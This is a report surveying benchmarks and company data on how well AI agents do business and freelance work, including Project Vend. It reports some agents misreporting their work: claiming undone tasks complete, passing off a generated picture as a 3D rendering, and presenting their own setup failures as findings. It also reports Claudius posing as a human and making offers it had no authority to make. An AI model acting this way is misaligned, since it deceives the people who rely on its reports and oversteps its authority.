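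The main example is the chain of workflows that could leave the designer without a secure phone. Suppose an employee has clearance level 3 and already holds three items. The agent has to assign two more, D and E, which both require level 3. Company policy forbids giving people equipment above their clearance, but at this point both assignments are allowed.

When the agent assigns D, the employee's fourth item, both workflows run. One lowers the employee's clearance to level 2, and the other removes every item that requires level 3, including D. The agent sees only a success message and then breaks the policy by assigning E to an employee who no longer has the clearance for it. The agent could have found the problem by rereading the employee's record between the two assignments, but the software's response gave it no reason to check.

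Agents attempted 50 tasks of this kind, averaging 13 steps each, under two conditions. In one, they saw only the software's normal responses. In the other, they also saw a log of the database changes that followed each action, but not the rules that caused them.

| Model | Success, no logs | Strict success, no logs | Success with logs | Strict success with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
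| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |

Without logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 16 of the 50 tasks but broke a rule in 14 of those 16. With logs, it reached the goal in 29 and broke a rule in 14.

The logs also made it easier to recognise a violation afterwards. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 read a completed sequence of actions and had to identify the broken rule and the action responsible. It was right in 4% of cases when it had only the software's responses and in 42% when it had the logs. It did worse when a sequence broke several rules, perhaps because those logs were about twice as long.

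Even with the logs, every model failed at least 70% of the tasks under strict scoring. Agents lost track of the status of users and items after many changes. Sometimes a workflow undid work that the agent had finished, and the agent still reported it as complete. Some tasks were impossible without breaking a rule. The instructions asked agents to report such tasks, but no model correctly identified them. The Claude models also sometimes produced output that the test software couldn't read, so some of their failures had nothing to do with workflows.

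Agents can't easily make up for missing logs by predicting the changes. When Gupta and colleagues asked models which database changes an action would cause, the overlap between the predicted and actual changes averaged only 18% to 22%. Real companies often can't supply complete logs, because they are expensive to keep and may require special access. Logs can also be very long; one update in the paper produced 88 logged changes across four tables.

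Hidden workflows would probably cause trouble less often in an ordinary office than they did in these tests. Experts designed the tasks to trigger rule-breaking chains, and the agents had to follow the steps in the order given, even where a shortcut would have avoided the problem. The 50 tasks also come from only ten templates, and the models are about a year old.

In another respect, the experiment may understate the effect of the workflows. The logs show the agent what the workflows changed, but the agent still has to read those changes and plan around them. Agents would probably do better with the workflows switched off than they did with logs, so the full effect is probably larger than the improvement from adding logs.

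### Facts that agents have to find or ask for

BizAgentBench tests whether agents can find the rules and facts a job depends on. Zhao and colleagues based its 50 tasks on procedures at a payments company. Some facts are in a collection of 789 documents, and the agent can learn others only by asking a simulated customer relevant questions.

An agent has to pass three sets of checks. It must achieve the customer's goal, follow the rules at every stage, and leave protected records alone. One task tests the second requirement with an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. The customer wants some interest corrected and an accountant paid $60 immediately and $40 two minutes later. The agent's first payment empties the account. After an $18.66 refund, a $50 correction and the second payment, the account ends with $28.66, but the run still fails because the balance fell below $20 after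 the first payment.

The checks can also fail an agent for an attempt that does no damage. In another task, an agent tried to make a payment before the customer had approved it. The software blocked the payment, but the run still failed.

Claude Opus 5 achieved strict success in 64.0% of its runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. GPT-6 Sol attempted each task three times and succeeded all three times on 40.0% of the tasks. If its chance of success had been the same on every attempt, it would have done so on only about 23%. Its successes were therefore concentrated on certain tasks, as GPT-5's were in METR's tests. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task only once, so how consistently it would succeed on repeated attempts is unknown.

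The strongest models seldom broke the rules. Claude Opus 5 did so in 4.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 5.3%. Each failed mostly because it didn't achieve the goal, which happened in about 36% of its runs. Weaker models also failed because they broke rules. Qwen3.8-27B achieved the goal in 42.0% of runs but broke rules in some of them, so its strict success rate was only 32.7%.

In World of Workflows, by contrast, most runs that reached the goal broke a rule when agents had no logs. The models in BizAgentBench are newer, which may explain part of the difference. But BizAgentBench's rules are also written down or available from the customer, whereas the violations in World of Workflows came from processes the agent couldn't see. Strong agents seem to follow rules fairly well when they can find out what the rules are and whether they are breaking them.

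To measure how missing facts affect performance, Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the same 50 tasks with extra information. Its strict success rate rose from 43.3% under normal conditions to 50.0% when the agent received the right documents at the start, and to 70.0% when the opening request contained everything the customer knew.

Giving the agent the right documents raised its score by only 6.7 points, which is surprising given how bad it was at finding them. It opened about 20 documents per task, while the researchers' solutions needed about five. A search for a rule on tax payments, for example, returned pages that used the same words but were about a different product. But even with the right pages, the agent had to interpret the rules and apply them across several linked payments. With only 50 tasks, the gain could also be due to chance.

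The gain of 26.7 points from giving the agent all of the customer's facts at the start is much harder to attribute to chance. Part of the gain comes from avoiding a long conversation in which the agent could forget or misunderstand something. Even with all the facts, the agent still failed on 30% of the tasks.

One task shows why knowing the facts may not be enough. A customer owes two suppliers $300 and $400 and will pay at most $75 in bank charges. One transfer can use a guarantee that protects it from unexpected deductions. If the agent uses the guarantee for the $300 payment, both suppliers receive the right amount, but the charges come to $80. The agent has to plan both payments together before sending either.

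Other experiments remove facts from fully specified tasks. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports that agents finished least often when the goal was missing, but had the lowest strict success when a constraint was missing. In a task that involved creating a storage bucket, agents finished 49 of 60 runs when the constraint was removed, and all 49 results violated it. A missing constraint is therefore more dangerous in practice than a missing goal, because the work looks finished. *LHAW* (2026), which examined failures on 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany, reports that when agents didn't know what output people expected, they produced work that fitted one reading of the request but didn't meet the need.

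Agents rarely ask for information they're missing. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), users left out some of their requirements, especially when they wanted information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Only 24% of all the questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said. When agents did ask about a missing requirement on an information task, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases.

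A clean coding task also becomes much harder when the agent has to get part of the description from someone else. In *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), agents worked on SWE-bench tasks from incomplete descriptions and could ask a simulated user for the rest. Starting with the full description raised GPT-5-mini's productivity score from 0.031 to 0.329, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.135 to 0.387. The paper concludes that missing information, not the ability to do the work, was the main obstacle. That is too strong, because the best score was still below 0.4 when agents had the full description.

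### Which kind of mess costs most

The table puts the main effects side by side. The first two rows show ordinary success rates and the others show strict success.

| Change | Model | Before | After | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal instead of screens | Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | 78.7% | −1.2 |
| One general API command instead of a tool catalogue | Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 79.2% | +40.0 |
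| Logs of database changes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 30% | +26 |
| Logs of database changes | GPT-5.1 | 2% | 14% | +12 |
| The right documents | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.3% | 50.0% | +6.7 |
| Everything the customer knows | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.3% | 70.0% | +26.7 |

The narrow tool catalogue had the largest effect, but it is the easiest problem to fix. A company can give its agents fuller access to the API without changing its records or rules. Hidden workflows and unstated facts are harder to remove because they are part of how the company works.

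The gains from logs and from customer facts are too similar to rank, especially since they were measured on different models. Hidden workflows may be the harder problem, since no model exceeded 30% strict success even with logs, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 70.0% with the customer's facts. But the tasks in World of Workflows were traps, and newer models might avoid more of them.

Giving a model the facts it is missing can help as much as using a better model. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was given all the customer's facts, it did at least as well as Claude Opus 5 did when it had to ask for them. Nobody has published results for Claude Opus 5 with all the facts supplied, so it is unclear how much the strongest models would gain.

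World of Workflows and BizAgentBench can detect large effects but not small ones, because with one attempt at each of 50 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The interface study has far more tasks, but most of them need only a few API calls within one system, and its checks don't cover side effects. In one run, an agent passed despite creating two records when the task called for one.

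The researchers' employers also have an interest in the results. ServiceNow sells one of the three platforms in the interface study, which recommends that companies build automation around APIs. Microsoft, where most of Mak's co-authors work, sells tools for building agents. Gupta and colleagues work at Skyfall AI and argue that agents need to learn models of a company's systems. Most of the BizAgentBench team works at Ant International, and the researchers rewrote the company's procedures to protect confidential details, so outsiders can't check how closely the tasks match the real work.

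None of these experiments varies several kinds of mess on the same tasks, so they can't show whether the effects add up. They may not, because a log of database changes and the rule those changes break are each of little use to an agent without the other. *EA-Bench* (2026) could test such combinations. Its 63 business tasks come in several versions that hide facts, add distractions, introduce conflicting statements or do several of these at once, while the goal and the true facts stay the same.

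## Tests on work that people were paid to do

Researchers wrote the tasks in World of Workflows and BizAgentBench to test agents, but other tests start from jobs that professionals have already done for pay. On the best known of these, the Remote Labor Index, the top score rose from 2.5% of projects in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Messy company software probably explains few of the remaining failures, because the index includes only projects that a freelancer could do alone from a written brief.

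### How the Remote Labor Index works

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, built the index with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. One of the index's 240 projects is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Another is a new version of a client's engagement ring with a differently shaped stone.

To collect the projects for *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) posted jobs in 43 categories on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and hired 358 people with long records there. These freelancers sold them 550 samples of past work for an average of $41 each. The researchers kept 207 and added others, mostly work they found online and had permission to use.

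Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals reported how long the job took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633. People may misremember their hours, but Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the reported times fit well with what the freelancers earned.

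The agent receives the brief and the files, works alone and submits its result. Three judges then compare the result with the professional's work, taking about 11 minutes each on average. They decide by majority whether the agent's work meets the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects it passes. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that an agent could satisfy a checklist and still produce unprofessional work.

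The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems because almost all the work failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers rechecked every result the judges had accepted, so few of the early passes are probably mistakes. They expect agreement to fall as agents produce more complex work.

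A second competent freelancer would probably score below 100% on this scale, because the standard is the original professional's work and the second freelancer would sometimes fall short of it. If judges accepted 68% of the second freelancer's work, as the maintainers in METR's study did with human code, a score of 41.3% would be about three-fifths of the human rate.

### From six projects to about a hundred

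In the first round of tests, Manus, a general-purpose agent, completed 6 of the 240 projects and GPT-5 completed 4. Manus succeeded mostly on cheaper jobs, so the 2.5% of projects it completed made up only 1.2% of the total value. Across all the agents, the successes were mainly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, written reports, and code for interactive charts.

The table shows how the best score has changed.

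| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The early scores may be too low. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only one hour per project and little of the relevant software. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored under 4% after the testers had fixed much of this, so the poor set-up can't have been the main problem.

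*Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, a June 2026 article in the trade magazine Human Resources Director, presented the index as a new Scale AI benchmark on which agents rarely met professional standards. In the article, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the index at Scale AI, said she "wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump", but the top score nearly quadrupled within a month.

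The July results also came from a more generous set-up. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It could spend $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more per token. The limit in the original tests was $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. A second agent acted as a demanding client: it opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for changes. The testers found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

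Better models also helped. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same set-up, about half Claude Fable 5's score, though with a smaller budget. The newest figure, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, is 41.3% for that model at high effort, or about 99 projects, compared with 51 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Agents still do far worse on these projects than on clean coding tasks. On the October leaderboards of Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% of the tasks in a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro but completed 17.9% of the freelance projects. This 81-point gap is larger than any between coding and office benchmarks, even though the freelance projects involve no hidden workflows, approvals or conflicting company records.

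### Why judges reject the work

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems that judges had described in roughly 400 evaluations from 2025. One piece of work could have several problems.

| Problem | Share of agents' work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
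| Inconsistent files | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

An agent could have caught many of these problems by opening its own files and looking at them. Mazeika and colleagues say that agents were often unable to check and correct their work, especially in architecture, games and web development, where checking the work means looking at it or using it.

The shares have probably changed since then, because newer agents make subtler mistakes. Claude Fable 5's engagement ring looked much better than those of earlier agents, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator instead of a rendering of its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures.

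Sehwag gives the example of a window design that looks beautiful but has the wrong dimensions, so nobody will pay for it. Some agents made this kind of mistake with floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches. This resembles breaking a company rule, except that the agent had been given the sketches.

None of the four categories involves a fact the agent couldn't have known, so they are weak evidence that unwritten knowledge limits useful work. They are even weaker evidence about dangerous autonomy, because a client will reject an animation for being ugly, a flaw that wouldn't matter in an intruder's program as long as it worked.

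### Berkeley's exam for agents

*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, uses programs to grade agents' work. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers collected 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries. The assignments would take a person hours to weeks, and include preparing a legal filing, building a financial model and designing a manufactured part. Yiyou Sun, one of the researchers, said they wanted to test predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027.

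The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, completed 26.2% of the assignments. Agents get no partial credit, so one missing file means failure. On average, all systems completed 2.6% of the hardest assignments. Codex completed 8.6% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 completed none. Spending more on computing didn't reliably help. One configuration cost $630 to run and succeeded 2.9% of the time.

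According to Scale Labs, the exam uses programmatic checks, which can verify that a financial model has the right total but not that a client would find it convincing. This may partly explain why the models rank differently on the exam and on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work. *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (UCLA Faculty Association, 2026), quoting a student newspaper, reports that GPT-5.5 passed 24% of the exam in June and Claude Fable 5 passed 22%. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5's score was two and a half times GPT-5.5's.

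The same two models also swapped ranks on Senior SWE-Bench when design was graded as well as function. The two benchmarks of paid work also contain different kinds of jobs, so the change in order can't be attributed entirely to the judging. But a company choosing an agent would benefit from looking at results graded the way its customers would grade them.

Both models are now several months old, and later ones would probably score higher on the exam.

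### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

Agents do far better on OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which also compares them with professionals. It covers 44 occupations and bases its tasks on the work of people with an average of 14 years' experience. In one task, the agent has to prepare a customer quote, as an account manager at a medical-equipment manufacturer would. It receives the request and a price list, looks up the relevant health standards online and produces a spreadsheet.

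Experts then compare the agent's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, for a score of 74%. Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and with Mercor's APEX-Agents.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them | Mostly old freelance jobs |
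| Information supplied | What the task needs | Much more than the task needs | What the task needs |
| Usual result | Office documents | A written answer | Designs, videos, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Human experts | A language model with a list of criteria | Human evaluators |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Missing context can't explain the 70-point gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because both tests give the agent the information it needs or let it look it up online. The gap is about as large for a single model. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest effort and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at medium effort.

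APEX-Agents is messier than either of them. Its folders contain duplicate files, unfinished projects and documents about other clients. The mess doesn't seem to be what stops current agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% on a newer version of APEX-Agents, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, but 21.3% on the freelance projects, which have tidy folders. The 30% from February may also have been low because Mercor had used language models to make the tasks harder.

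Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better work on a benchmark when given more context. This fits the result in BizAgentBench, where an agent improved a lot when it received all the customer's facts at the start.

Length may not explain the difference in results, even though the freelance projects took people about four times as long as the GDPval tasks. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took people, agents did no worse on the longer ones and, if anything, slightly better. Current agents can't transcribe a piece of music, which may take a skilled person little time, but they can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours. Longer jobs may still be harder within each type of work, and combining many types could hide this. But this result is very different from METR's results on software, where success falls steadily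 as tasks get longer.

The share of work accepted depends heavily on how strict the judge is. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge to accept the same share of earlier agents' work as people did, then used it on two new models. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. An AI judge may miss flaws such as GPT-5.5's fake picture of the bathroom, which a judge could discover only by opening and inspecting the 3D model.

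A lenient judge can therefore triple the score for the same work. But tripling the 4% from February would give only 12%. GDPval also uses human judges, who may have been more lenient, but they would have had to be extraordinarily lenient to account for a score of 74%.

The kind of work the agent has to produce best explains the difference. Most GDPval tasks end in office documents, which consist largely of text and numbers. The freelance projects in the index often require several matching files, made in programs for animation, engineering or sound. The agents' successes on the index fit this explanation. They included reports and code for charts, as well as logos and sound effects that an agent could produce with a single tool.

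The available software also made the work harder. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the engineering program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so the agents had to use less capable substitutes. A freelancer could have used the standard programs.

GDPval's score may also be slightly inflated, because about 5% of its tasks involve working from the viewpoint of a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier when the agent can look up what happened.

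### Epoch AI's own work

Freelance projects and GDPval tasks come with all the materials needed to do them. Epoch AI came closer to testing an ordinary job by giving agents work that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The agents had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. An agent that meets 65% of the criteria may therefore not be able to take over any of the tasks yet, though its drafts may still save somebody time.

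One of the mistakes would have been easy to miss, and it would have misled a manager who read only the conclusion. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the tested models so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six newer and older models met Epoch's standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 was among those that fell short, despite scoring 41.3% on the freelance projects. However, the results cover only one small organisation, and Epoch drops tasks that agents have mastered. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

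### No colleagues and no live systems

Scale AI chose freelance work partly because the projects are complete and self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and team jobs, such as project management. They also excluded back-end programming, which their judging software couldn't easily display, and jobs whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results.

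The researchers also tidied up the projects they kept by asking the freelancers about unclear briefs and missing files. In the example of the designer's laptop, this would be like someone finding out about the graphics card and adding it to the ticket before the agent started. The index therefore can't show whether an agent would notice that something was missing.

These tests also don't use live company systems, so an agent can't do lasting damage and no hidden workflow can undo its work. Brand and Burnham add that the tasks ignore a company's wider policies and strategy, and that removing confidential details may have simplified the data.

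The tests leave out client feedback, which makes them harder for agents. A freelancer can show the client a draft and fix, say, the prongs on a ring after the client complains, but an agent in these tests cannot. An agent that often comes close might do much better with one round of comments, though the client would then be doing some of the checking.

A separate Scale Labs benchmark, HiL-Bench, tests whether agents recognise that information is missing and ask a useful question. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7%. In September 2026, Scale Labs also introduced READY, a set of industry benchmarks in which agents work alongside people in real workflows.

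## Agents at work inside companies

Agents in a live company face the messiness that tests leave out, but the share of work they complete depends on both what they can do and what people let them do. Suppose agents complete 8% of a company's tickets. They may have received 10% of the tickets and completed 80% of those, or received 80% and completed 10%. The company is cautious about assigning work to agents in the first case, and the agents fail at most of the work they receive in the second. Telling these cases apart requires records of which tasks people handed over and how each one ended, and few companies publish them.

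### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published some. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents, estimates how often the agents finish a task without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
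|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which means running a finished model and delivering its answers to users. The lower figure is for programming, even though that is where agents do best on benchmarks. One possible reason is that new serving code has to fit a large system already in use, whereas an agent monitoring a training run only has to notice that something has gone wrong.

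An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains how the company judged task success between January and July. An "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records into categories, decided whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

Leaving out unclear cases can change the result a great deal. Suppose researchers hand over 100 tasks, and the classifier finds 28 successes, 32 failures and 40 unclear cases. The reported success rate is 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI updated its method for the comparison between March and October, so the later figures may treat unclear cases differently.

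Counting only the tasks that agents complete without help is also a stricter measure of success. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. For example, if agents complete 60 of 100 such tasks and a person steps in on 32 of those 60, the success rate is 60% overall and 28% without help.

OpenAI cautions that the rise since March may partly reflect what researchers chose to delegate. If agents always succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, raising the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 39% would lift the average success rate from 36% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. But OpenAI also reports that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would hold the success rate down.

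Together, the two October figures imply that an agent's chance of finishing a task unaided falls to 50% when the task would take a human a little over two hours. The longest time horizon METR reported that autumn was 27 hours, about twelve times as long. Messiness could explain the difference, but so could whose working time was counted. Going by METR's small comparison of contractors and maintainers, work that takes an outsider 27 hours would take an insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours, a range that includes OpenAI's figure. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, its live tasks may be no harder for agents than METR's tests, but if they assume an outsider, agents can handle only much shorter tasks in live work than in those tests.

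Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that agents cope well with one company's peculiarities. Staff reported that agents excel at troubleshooting OpenAI's internal research infrastructure, which no outside model could have learned about from public documents. Several teams had held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical-support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. This evidence is anecdotal and indirect, but it concerns the local knowledge that agents are supposed to lack.

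Judgement seems to be a greater weakness. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce is high-level planning. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises interviews in which researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". The researchers said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Even so, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep frontier agents for three months.

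OpenAI has a commercial reason to present its agents as capable, since it sells them. High success rates would also support its political call for caution. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, points out that the September report appeared alongside an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

### How much research Claude leads

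Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of the share of research and development that AI performs itself. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and longer tasks count for more. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

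Anthropic's figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because it is a share of all the research work, while OpenAI's is a share of only the work that people had already chosen to delegate. Anthropic's figure therefore rises when people delegate more, even if the agents get no better. Claude also provides some of Anthropic's ratings, so it helps to assess its own contribution.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data, gives some reason to think that the delegated work is useful. According to The Rundown AI, the assessment's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. If so, agents working inside a real company are helping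 to improve its products as well as producing more code. But METR had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

AI laboratories are also unusually favourable places for agents compared with a business such as a shop. Their staff understand the models, their work is largely code, and they can try new things without having to convince a finance department.

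### A shop run by Claude

In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stacked the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the experiment and summarises the first.

In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it quoted low prices and optimistic delivery times without checking either. It gave away items, gave discounts to almost anyone who pressed for them, and sold tungsten cubes at a large loss. It once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", but saw ways to fix most of the failures.

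For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5, and rebuilt much of the agent's working environment. The table lists some early failures with the changes that addressed them.

| Failure in phase one | Change in phase two |
|---|---|
| Selling below cost | The inventory system always showed what the shop had paid |
| Unrealistic prices and delivery times | Instructions to research both before answering a request |
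| Ordering goods for customers who might not pay | Payment links, so that customers could pay first |
| Losing track of customers and orders | Customer-management software and reminders |
| Indiscriminate discounts | Stricter instructions and a second agent as manager |

The shop then made a profit in most weeks and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the forced checks among the most effective changes and writes that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters". Many of the other changes gave the agent a fact or tool it had lacked, and missing facts had hurt results in BizAgentBench too.

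The managing agent, Seymour Cash, helped much less. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved roughly 89% of them. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that both ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. A company that has one agent approve another's purchases may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

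A separate agent for custom clothing and gifts, Clothius, worked better. It had its own design tools, and it let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

Several failures in the second phase involved authority or law. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to make the offer, and the wage was below California's minimum. During a vote on a name for the managing agent, an employee claimed without evidence to speak for a whole department. Claudius believed the claim and eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive.

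These customers were trying to trick the agent, a difficulty that most office benchmarks leave out. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made Claudius behave like a friend who wants to be nice. An agent that processes refunds or expense claims would face the same pressure from people who gain when it gives in, though few would try as persistently as Anthropic's staff.

Project Vend doesn't show which change made the shop profitable, because Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and division of work over the same period, and customers grew tired of haggling. The second phase also ended a year ago and used models several generations behind the current ones. The experiment does show that a better-organised workplace and a newer model can together turn a failing agent into a moderately successful one within months, though the successful agent still needed people to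 rescue it.

### How long people leave agents alone

Larger studies of deployed agents measure how much independence people allow them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined the use of its coding agent, Claude Code. In each turn, the agent works until it finishes or stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

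The time agents spent working grew steadily, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. If it depended only on the models' ability, it should have jumped with each release. More likely, users also came to trust the agents more, set them larger tasks or found better ways to supervise them.

Experienced users of Claude Code gave the agent more freedom and interrupted it more often. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. Beginners who approve every command have little need to interrupt, while experts let the agent run and stop it when it goes wrong. The interruption rate is therefore not a failure rate, and it can rise as users trust the agent more.

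Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Together, these changes are better evidence that the agents became more capable than either would be alone.

Builders outside the AI laboratories have given agents less autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 detailed case studies. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Practitioners said reliability was their greatest difficulty, largely because it was hard to tell whether an agent's work was correct. The survey is a year old and covers systems that reached users, so it leaves out abandoned projects.

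Close supervision can make sense even for a very capable agent if its mistakes are expensive. Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders and gets 98% of them right. If each bad order costs $500, the 20 mistakes cost $10,000. Having a person check every order at $1 each costs $1,000, so the company should check them all as long as the checks catch most of the mistakes. If the same agent's mistakes cost only $20 each, they total $400, and checking every order would cost more than it saves.

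Someone using an agent to attack another company isn't harmed by the damage it causes and has little reason to stop the agent every ten steps. The limits that builders set are therefore poor evidence of how far a harmful agent could get.

### More code, but few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not keep pace with coding activity either.

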